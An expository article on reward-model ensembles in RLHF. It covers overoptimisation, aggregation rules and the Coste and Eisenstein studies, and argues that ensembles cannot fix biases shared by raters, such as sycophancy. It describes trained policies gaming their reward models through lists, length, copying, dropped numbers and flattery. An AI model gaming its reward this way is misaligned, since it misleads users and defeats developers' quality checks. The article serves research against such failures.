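# Reward-model ensembles as a check on sycophancy, and how biases shared by human raters limit them

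## Reward models, ensembles and flattery

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much human raters would like that answer. Companies that build chat assistants train reward models because human judgment is slow and costly. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to predict their choices. It can then score far more answers than people could read. The companies use those scores to train the language model that writes the answers, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

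A reward model's scores contain errors, and a policy trained hard to get high scores drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. A common remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, in the hope that they will not all overrate the same answer. How much this helps depends on whether the ensemble's members make the same mistakes. One worry is that they all overrate flattery, because they usually learn from the same raters, and raters may like answers that agree with them.

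### From comparisons to scores

Preference data consist of prompts with two answers each and a label for the answer that a rater preferred. To turn the labels into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ is then

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

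The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula. A probability suits this data better than a rule that names a winner, because raters often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%.

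The formula has no term for accuracy. If raters prefer one sort of answer 73% of the time, the fitted scores put that sort about one point ahead, whatever reason the raters had.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change any probability. This is harmless for a single reward model but not for an ensemble, as explained below.

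### Two ways of using the score

The simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Increasing n strengthens the selection for answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the second way, reinforcement learning changes the policy's own weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take an answer from the trained policy, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting model, and take the logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the trained policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Training then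 maximises

average reward − λ × KL(trained policy, starting model),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write out the ideal solution. Each answer keeps its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/λ) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. With λ at 0.5, an answer that scores one point higher than a rival gains on it by a factor of about 7.4. In practice an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) only approximates this solution.

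Best-of-n also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting model. The KL divergence between the two is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, using the natural logarithm. Researchers can therefore vary the optimisation pressure in both methods and plot quality against it.

### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an OpenAI experiment on what happens as policies are optimised harder against a reward model. Tracking true quality with human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and defined its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion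 parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies alone and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. This is overoptimisation: pushing the learned reward so far that true quality stops rising or declines. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fitted the gold score:

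- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gains and β measures how fast they turn into losses. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results of a run with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, which postpones the decline.

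In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty acted much like stopping early. The policy moved a shorter distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same distance does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

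Part of the shortfall has a simple statistical cause. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Of every extra point of proxy score, the true share is on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance. If quality and error vary equally, half of each point is real. But half a point is still a gain, so this mechanism alone can never make quality fall. Gao and colleagues blamed the fall mainly on answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, for instance, and a reward model that has learned "longer is better" will go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

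More preference data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew with the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40% over that five-hundredfold increase in data.

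### Combining several reward models

If more data helps so slowly, it is natural to look for a way of getting more out of the data already there, and an ensemble is one. Its designer has to choose an aggregation rule, the way to combine the members' scores for an answer into one:

- The mean adds up the scores and divides by the number of members.
- The median takes the middle score.
- The minimum takes the lowest score, which amounts to trusting the most pessimistic member.
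- The mean minus a penalty lowers the average when the members disagree. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance of the scores; Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, subtract the standard deviation.

Taking the mean of the members' scores is not a cautious rule, as Coste and colleagues point out, because one badly inflated score still raises the average. Taking the minimum guards against inflated scores as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but one member that severely underrates a good answer can give it a low combined score.

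The other choice is how to make the members differ. Training the same network twice on the same data with identical random numbers would produce the same reward model, so designers vary the random seed. In a finetune ensemble, all members start from one network pretrained on a large body of general text, and the seed changes only the later training on preference data. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, the seed set the initial weights of the small output layer that produces the score and the order of the comparisons during training.

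The members of a pretrain ensemble also differ in their pretraining seed, which makes them more varied but takes far more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The seed determined each network's initial weights and the sample of text it was trained on. They then finetuned every copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. In both kinds of ensemble, the members usually learn from the same labels.

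The free constant in the Bradley–Terry formula causes a problem when an ensemble combines scores by median or minimum. Suppose three members score two answers, A and B, to one prompt. Members 1 and 2 give A 0.5 and B −0.5, while member 3 gives A −0.5 and B 0.5. The median is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so A wins, as it should when two of the three members favour it. Adding ten points to both of member 1's scores and subtracting ten from both of member 2's leaves each member's preference, and its fit to the preference data, unchanged. But member 3 now supplies the median for both answers, so B wins. If the ensemble used the minimum instead, member 2's scores alone would determine the result.

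The mean still ranks A above B, because the shifts add the same amount to both answers. A median, a minimum or a penalty for disagreement is meaningful only if the members share a zero point for each prompt. Without one, the penalty mostly measures the arbitrary shifts. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in every pair towards zero. Gao and colleagues had recentred each reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero. That makes whole models comparable, but a single shift per model cannot remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

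### What counts as flattery

Sycophancy, or flattery, means endorsing the user's stated or implied view, or praising the user, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Researchers define the term in different ways, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fragmented construct. Unwarranted praise was among the behaviours that the experts surveyed for that paper most consistently recognised as sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition that is easier to measure. They take only prompts in which the user holds a false belief and record how often the answer endorses it. The belief can be implicit, as when a user asks why so-called experts lie about climate change.

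The restriction to false beliefs matters because it is correct to agree with a user who is right. A test that counted every agreeing answer as sycophantic would penalise a model for confirming that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) makes the same point about opinions and self-assessments, and reserves "sycophancy" for agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

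Excessive praise differs from agreement with a false belief, though the two often occur together. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. An answer that calls the user brilliant and confirms the 5 does both. An answer could also call the user brilliant but give 6, or confirm the 5 without praise.

They also found this difference inside language models. For each behaviour, they took a model's average internal activity when the behaviour was present and subtracted the average when it was absent, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. Adding the direction for praise made the model praise more but barely changed its agreement with false claims. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement increased that agreement, with little effect on praise. Their main tests used simple arithmetic and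 factual questions, which are a narrow base for claims about conversation in general, although they report the same separation in harder multi-turn dialogues. The result concerns models that write answers, not reward models, but it is a good reason not to assume that a reward model that scores false agreement correctly will also score praise correctly.

False agreement is easier to study than praise because someone can check whether the belief the model agrees with is true. There is often no fact to check praise against, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not try to separate deserved from undeserved praise.

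### One member wrong, or all of them

An example with invented numbers shows which errors an ensemble can correct. A good answer has a true quality of 1 and a bad answer −1, and three ensemble members score both on scales with the same zero point. In the first case, member 1 overrates the bad answer by three points while the other two score it about right. In the second, all three overrate it by about three points.

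| | Good answer | Bad answer, one member wrong | Bad answer, all members wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Member 2 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Member 3 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | −1.1 | 1.9 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

When member 1 is the only reward model, the bad answer wins in both cases. When only one member errs, every rule in the table restores the right order. The mean comes closest to failing. If member 1 had given the bad answer more than 5 points, the mean would also have ranked that answer first, but the median would not have changed. When all three members err together, every rule picks the bad answer. The penalty for disagreement does not help, because the members' scores for the bad answer are as close together as their scores for the good one.

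Eisenstein and colleagues give examples of both cases from real reward models. In the first, one member gave an off-topic answer a high score, but the ensemble gave it a lower one. In the second, all the members gave high scores to a long-winded reply to another prompt, though it failed to answer the question. Overall, they found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't remove it.

An ensemble member's score can be written as the sum of the answer's true quality, an error shared by all members, and an error specific to that member. Averaging k members leaves the shared error unchanged but divides the variance of the member-specific errors by k if those errors are independent.

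If quality and error have equal variances, the formula for lucky errors implies that half of each extra point of score from a single reward model reflects real quality. Averaging five models with fully independent errors raises that share to 83%. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five raises it to only 62.5%, and adding more models can't raise it above two thirds.

Flattery could enter the scores as either kind of error. One reward model might overrate agreeable answers because of its random seed, in which case the other members would outvote it. Or the preference might already be in the labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, all else equal, human raters in a widely used comparison dataset favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for validating answers weak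 and uneven across datasets. The gold-model experiment cannot show whether flattery belongs in the table's middle column, where one member errs and the others correct it, or in the last, where they all err together, because its labels were correct by construction. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people intend as a separate source of overoptimisation that their set-up leaves out.

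## Ensembles tested against a simulated true reward

A gold model can score the "true" quality of any answer, which makes it convenient for testing ensembles. In 2023 Coste and colleagues used one in what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. They rebuilt the experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models, and added deliberately wrong labels and ensembles of small reward models.

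### The set-up

The gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public project that supplies instructions and human preference labels. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The ensemble members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the results are for the 44-million-parameter size.

The policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. One version of the dataset kept these labels unchanged. In a second version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. In a further check, they flipped 35%.

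An ensemble normally had five members, which differed only in their random seed. All five learned from the same comparisons, including the same wrong labels. Splitting the data between them would have made them more varied but made each a worse reward model. The trained models reached 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

For best-of-n, the policy generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours of computing on A100 chips. For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran PPO for 3,000 steps, or 6,000 with the largest reward models, where the policy changed more slowly. They extended one experiment to 10,000 steps.

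They compared three aggregation rules. With rᵢ(x, y) for the score from member i and k for the number of members, these are:

- mean: R_mean(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- worst case: R_min(x, y) = minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- uncertainty-weighted: R_unc(x, y) = R_mean(x, y) − w · (1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − R_mean(x, y))²

For the weight w on disagreement, 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, though most reasonable values did well.

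### Results for best-of-n

With correct labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's. With 25% of labels flipped, the advantage grew to about 75% (the abstract gives 70%). The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation in either condition, but the mean did when labels were flipped.

The result with correct labels is a weaker test of the ensembles than it looks, because there was little overoptimisation for them to prevent. Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce overoptimisation at this search budget without flipping labels.

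A percentage gain in a reward score also depends on where the scale has its zero, which makes the win rates easier to interpret. For each prompt, the researchers checked whether the ensemble's answer or a single model's answer had the higher gold score. With 44-million-parameter members and 25% of labels flipped, the ensemble won 57.8% of the time under the mean, 58.3% under the worst case and 58.2% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. By this measure the choice of rule hardly mattered. The other two sizes, again with 25% of labels flipped, show where it did:

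| Member size and method | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under reinforcement learning, an ensemble of the smallest models did no better than a single model when it averaged its members' scores. Penalizing disagreement added seven or eight points at both sizes, compared with one to four points under best-of-n. But the reinforcement learning figures are noisier, varying by three or four points depending on which single model is the opponent.

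Training five reward models and keeping only the one with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons may not be a reliable alternative to using all five as an ensemble. In the experiment, the 44-million-parameter model with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimise, while some models with lower losses did. Held-out loss, the usual check on a reward model, therefore did not predict which models would overoptimise.

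### Results for reinforcement learning

Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 for the same protection, and the stronger penalty restricted the policy so much that its final score fell. The mean rule was in between, and with flipped labels it gave its best final score at a coefficient of 0.1.

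The 10,000-step run used ensemble members with 44 million parameters each, a coefficient of 0.01 and 25% flipped labels. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best values throughout, and Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop training early. One set of runs with a single PPO seed is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, although the ensembles also kept their advantage when 35% of the labels were wrong.

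Disagreement between members during training helps explain why the penalty works. With correct labels, the variance between members started low and almost tripled as the policy trained on their mean. With 25% of labels flipped, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule with w = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean had evidently found answers that some members overrated and others did not, and the penalty removed the incentive to produce them.

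Increasing the ensemble from three members to four visibly improved results, but adding a fifth made little difference in most cases. Ensembling also added to the gains from larger reward models and more training data.

### What random flips leave out

The gold score is only a prediction of human preferences. Coste and colleagues print several answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. Reinforcement learning against a single reward model produced a long paragraph that keeps repeating that the airport is a major hub. The four answers produced with the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules were more readable, and the researchers count them as strong results. All four name Seattle–Tacoma, but they put it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away.

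The gold model was trained on human comparisons, so it may share the raters' biases. If they preferred answers that agreed with them, the gold model would probably score such answers highly too, and flattery would count as quality in the experiment. Neither of the paper's two sample prompts, about the airport and an analogy for cloud computing, contains a user opinion to agree with.

Suppose, though, that the gold score were a perfect measure of quality. The simulated raters would then make mistakes, but without leaning in any direction. Take a group of similar pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let P be the share of pairs in which the gold model prefers the correction, and let ε be the share of labels flipped at random. The share of labels that favour the correction becomes

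P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P), which gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

Random flips shrink the majority but can't reverse it unless ε exceeds one half. Flipping 25% of the labels leaves half the original margin, and flipping 35% leaves 30%. A reward model with enough data will still rank the two kinds of answer correctly, because wrong labels in one direction offset wrong labels in the other.

Much of this cancelling happens inside each reward model, across its thousands of training examples. Averaging several members then removes only the remaining error that differs between them. All five members were trained on the same flipped labels, so averaging could not remove any error those labels caused in all of them. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) also swapped 25% of their training labels and found that averaging the scores of two reward models did not reduce memorisation of the swapped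 labels. Coste and colleagues saw higher variance with flipped labels, which suggests that each member also fitted the noise partly in its own way. Their ensembles could correct some of the error because of these differences.

The experiment is good evidence that ensembles help against errors that vary with the random seed, including those caused by noisy labels. It does not show whether they help against flattery, which would come from a consistent bias in the labels. Ensembles have done less well when trained on labels from people, whose mistakes may not be random.

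### Flipping labels towards agreement

A small change would turn the same design into a test of flattery. Instead of flipping labels at random, the researcher would flip them only when they favour the correcting answer, and leave labels that favour agreement alone. If ε is now the share of pro-correction labels that change, then

P′ = (1 − ε)P,

and agreement wins the majority as soon as ε exceeds 1 − 1/(2P). With ε at 25%, that happens wherever the gold model preferred the correction in fewer than two thirds of the pairs.

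Suppose the simulated true reward scores the correction higher than the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs. If a reward model assigns the same score difference to every pair, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the correction 0.4 points ahead. Flipping 25% of all labels at random reduces that lead to 0.2 points. Flipping 25% of only the pro-correction labels changes just 15% of all labels, but it puts the agreeing answer 0.2 points ahead. More data with the same bias would make the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

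Adding more members would not help either, at least in this simple calculation. Even if each member had its own raters, and so its own random draw of flipped labels, every draw would be biased in the same direction. If the flips were random instead, separate draws would make the members' errors more independent and their average more accurate. Running the simulation with both shared and separate draws would show how much of an ensemble's benefit depends on the kind of error and how much on whether the members share raters.

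The test would need prompts in which the user states a belief that a program can check, such as a wrong sum, so that the measure of truth doesn't depend on a gold model's preferences. It would also need a control dataset with the same number of flips placed at random. The main measurement would be the reward tilt, the average score of answers that agree with a false belief minus the average score of answers that correct it. Tracking the share of selected answers that agree with a false belief as n grows would show the tilt's effect under stronger optimization.

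If the argument above is right, the ensemble should beat its single members in the control condition and lose most of that advantage on false agreement when the flips all favour the user. If the ensemble still reduced false agreement in that case, its members must have learned the bias towards the user to different degrees, even though all their labels contained it.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to train as one, and all five must score every answer. Several groups have looked for versions that need less computation. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents efficient ensembles developed at about the same time as Coste and colleagues' work, and reports similar conclusions.

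Ramé and colleagues went furthest in reducing the computation needed for scoring. They trained several reward models and averaged their corresponding weights to get a single network. Averaging usually ruins networks trained from scratch, because they can store the same knowledge in incompatible places. It works for reward models finetuned from the same pretrained network because their weights stay close enough together that the average is also a sensible model.

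The method therefore requires models with the same pretraining and architecture. The averaged models differ in the order of their training data and in settings such as the learning rate. They can also start from different checkpoints, saved while the pretrained network was learning to follow instructions. Because averaging leaves only one network, there is no disagreement to measure or penalise.

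Ramé and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, with labels from a large language model in place of human raters. Averaging the weights of two reward models produced better policies than averaging their scores. Averaging the weights of six did better still, but they did not compare this with averaging the scores of six. A policy trained on the six-model average won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single reward model. The language model that supplied the labels also judged these comparisons, so they could not reveal any bias in its judgment.

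A simplified model with two layers and many members can explain why averaging weights reduces the memorising of swapped labels. If a fraction p of the training runs learn to use some feature of the answers, averaging the scores gives that feature an influence proportional to p, while averaging the weights makes its influence proportional to p². A feature that one run in five learns then counts for 0.04 instead of 0.2, but a feature that every run learns counts for 1 under both methods.

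Averaging the weights reduces quirks that individual members pick up in training, but it doesn't remove a preference that runs through all the labels. If every member had learned to reward agreement, the averaged model would reward it just as strongly. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with summary length. If each reward model relies mainly on length, their method will probably do so too.

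### Low-rank ensembles

A second approach keeps the ensemble members separate but makes them small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only an adapter, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to those weights. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five adapters on one shared network. For a 7-billion-parameter network, the five together were 1.25% of its size.

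Members that share so much tend to give similar scores. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly at the start of policy training and then could no longer distinguish good answers from those of an overoptimised policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective to push the adapters' matrices apart. Disagreement then grew more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

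For summarisation, they relabelled the data with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, much as Coste and colleagues had done, but without adding wrong labels. Optimising the mean of the five scores still led to marked overoptimisation, but subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation eliminated it. They also trained on human labels for a question-answering task, where the penalised ensemble again beat a single reward model, but another reward model scored the answers there too.

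The members still differ in their adapters because of random starting values and the added term. That term acts on the weights regardless of what they encode, so five adapters can have very different matrices and still all reward agreement with the user, since they learn from the same labels. The adapters also save less computation than the parameter count suggests, because, as *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* points out, every answer still has to go through each adapter during policy training.

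### Merged experts

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, start from a mixture-of-experts network, in which some layers have several alternative versions, called experts, and a router selects among them for each piece of text. They create eight experts by copying the relevant layers of one language model. One expert is always active, and the router selects two, four or six of the other seven. They train the network on preference data, then merge all eight experts into a single set of layers by a weighted average, in which the always-active expert has a fixed weight of 0.75.

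The experts begin as exact copies and specialise because they process different pieces of text, whereas members of an ordinary ensemble differ because of their random seeds. Little of that specialisation can survive the merging, since the seven routed experts share the remaining quarter of the weight. As with Ramé and colleagues' method, the result is one network without any measure of disagreement.

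Fu and Xue trained their reward models on human preference labels from AlpacaFarm and used a 13-billion-parameter gold model trained on the same labels. On a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, they compared their method with four-member ensembles using each of Coste and colleagues' three rules, and with a weight average of three reward models. The versions of their method with four or six selected experts generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles and the weight average. Their gold scores still fell after peaking, but ended well above those of an ordinary single reward model.

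A separate comparison, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, gave less clear results. With six selected experts, the method won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, and the rest were ties. With four, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The method's clearest advantage is speed. The merged model scored answers as fast as a single reward model and took about twice as long to train, while the four-member ensemble took about four times as long as a single model both to score answers and to train.

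Fu and Xue note that ensembles and weight averages remain vulnerable when the reward models share a bias. Their experts and gold model all learned from the same set of labels, so a bias in those labels could persist throughout the experiment without lowering any gold score.

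## Ensembles trained on human preference data

Coste and colleagues introduced labeling errors at random in their simulation, but human raters err in more regular ways. At about the same time, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human comparisons. Their study is detailed enough to trace the origin of some mistakes that ensembles don't correct.

### The reward models, tasks and evaluators

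Each ensemble combined five of the 25 reward models for its task and size. The reward models were built on T5 networks with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. Even in a pretrain ensemble, the members shared an architecture and training objective, and their text samples all came from one collection of web text. They were therefore less diverse than a set of models from different companies would be.

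There were three tasks:

- Summaries of Reddit posts. Raters had compared pairs of summaries of the same post.
- Helpful dialogue. Raters had compared two possible next replies from an assistant. The dataset has 44,000 examples, and the researchers used half of the training set for the reward models and half for the policy.
- Factual summaries of news articles. Here the reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another, so rater preferences played no part.

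For best-of-n, the policy generated up to 64 Reddit summaries per post or up to 32 replies per conversation. For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each of several strengths of the KL penalty λ. Coste and colleagues instead followed single runs as the policy moved away from its starting point. A policy in the middle of a run may not yet have reached the best score available at its distance from that point, so the two sets of curves are not directly comparable.

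Two evaluators judged the results. One was T5-XXL, a larger T5 reward model finetuned on the same data as the ensemble members. On held-out Reddit summaries, it was 79.5% accurate, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data. The researchers prompted it to choose the better of two answers, showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Because each pair required 16 verdicts, they used PaLM 2 only for the largest reward models.

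### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). Accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to train more than one model.

The differences came out once a reward model had to choose. Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries and then had the other reward models score its pick. At the largest size, an unselected summary scored 0.67 on average, and the picks scored as follows:

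| Scored by | Average score | Gain over an unselected summary |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that made the pick | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretrained network | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others from different pretrained networks | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About 11% of the apparent gain disappears when only the finetuning seed changes, and 24% disappears when the pretraining seed changes too. The gap is similar in larger models, with losses of 6% and 20% at 220 million parameters.

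Even the 24% probably understates how much of the gain was false, because an error that all 25 reward models share raises all three scores in the table equally. Comparing the models can't reveal such an error.

The reward models also often disagreed about which summary was best. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, two of the largest models agreed 43% of the time if they were finetuned from the same pretrained network, and 26% of the time if they came from different ones. Random picks would agree 1.6% of the time. Members of a finetune ensemble, which all come from one pretrained network, therefore share a good deal from the start, including some errors that a different pretraining seed would have changed.

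### Best-of-n

The win rate here is the share of prompts for which T5-XXL scored the selected answer above an answer from the starting policy. These are the results for 3-billion-parameter members, with the mean as the aggregation rule:

| | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

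On summaries, the output chosen by a single reward model sometimes fails to beat the starting policy. A pretrain ensemble removes about a third of these failures, and a finetune ensemble removes about a seventh. On dialogue, the finetune ensemble provides most of the improvement, and varying the pretraining adds only about one point.

When PaLM 2 judged the same answers, single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble's lead over the finetune ensemble was significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

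A single larger reward model can provide some of this improvement. On summaries, a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter members had a win rate of 85.0%, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model, although the ensemble has somewhat more parameters in total. On dialogue, the ensemble had the higher win rate, 79.2% compared with 77.9%.

The aggregation rule mattered little. The mean was at or near the top in almost every case, and at the largest size it scored 90.0% on summaries, against 88.3% for the minimum. On summaries, the cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest members, where the mean minus the standard deviation scored 73.1% and the plain mean 72.1%. So penalizing disagreement, which helped so much in the simulated reinforcement learning runs, improved almost nothing in best-of-n with human labels.

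### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and ensembles helped more as optimization pressure increased. This was clearest in dialogue with the smallest ensemble members. The table shows T5-XXL's average score for the final policies, again with the mean as the aggregation rule. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and more optimization pressure.

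| λ | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When the penalty is strong, the choice of reward makes little difference to the policy's performance. As the penalty weakens, the policy trained on a single reward model deteriorates first, and at λ = 0.025 it does much worse than under the strongest penalty. The policy trained on the finetune ensemble starts to deteriorate at a slightly weaker penalty and falls nearly as far. The policy trained on the pretrain ensemble reaches the highest score in the table, then also declines.

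Larger ensemble members delayed the decline. As scored by T5-XXL, policies trained on pretrain ensembles got worse only when the members had 220 million parameters, while some policies trained on finetune ensembles also got worse at 770 million. A policy trained on a single reward model could get worse even when that model had 3 billion parameters. On dialogue, its score fell from 2.32 at λ = 0.025 to 2.25 at λ = 0.01, while the score of the pretrain ensemble's policy rose from 2.55 to 2.65.

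Varied pretraining helped less consistently than the best-of-n results suggest. For Reddit summaries at the largest size and the weakest penalty, pretrain and finetune ensembles scored almost the same when using the mean, at 2.37 and 2.36, both far above the single reward model's 1.73. When using the median, the pretrain ensemble scored 2.43 and the finetune ensemble 2.21. For factual news summaries, ensembles of either kind barely improved on a single reward model.

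### The exploits that survived

Scores from another reward model can rise while answers get worse in ways that model also fails to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore looked for visible changes in the answers that distinguished the trained policies from both the starting policy and the preference data, and found five. They tracked each change over training, both in policies trained on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models and in policies trained on each member alone.

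In dialogue, the share of the policy's answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were formatted as lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers.

The policy's summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they copied from the posts. In the preference data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, but the policy's summaries ended up far longer than either.

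In the factuality task, news summaries quickly became shorter and lost their numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble led to the same easy strategy, which is probably why combining them helped so little.

These tests used the more diverse kind of ensemble, and it still had the same five habits as its members. This evidence made Eisenstein and colleagues more pessimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, who had found that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling.

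### Two sources of shared error

The lists are the strangest of the five changes, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. A reward model that learned only how raters felt about lists in general should have scored answers the same with or without them. The members that scored lists higher must have extrapolated from something else in the data, perhaps a preference among raters for answers that look organised or offer several options, and applied it to lists in conversations where a list was out of place. The members had the same architecture and similar pretraining text, so it is not surprising that several of them extrapolated in the same direction.

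Length and copying fit Gao and colleagues' explanation of overoptimisation. The reward models correctly learned a slight preference of the raters. That preference may even have been sensible within the training data, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. The policy then increased length and copying well beyond the range in that data.

The disappearance of numbers from the summaries fits neither description very well. A summary without figures makes fewer claims that could be false, so the reward model may have scored it correctly for factual support. The training target did not include whether the summary was informative.

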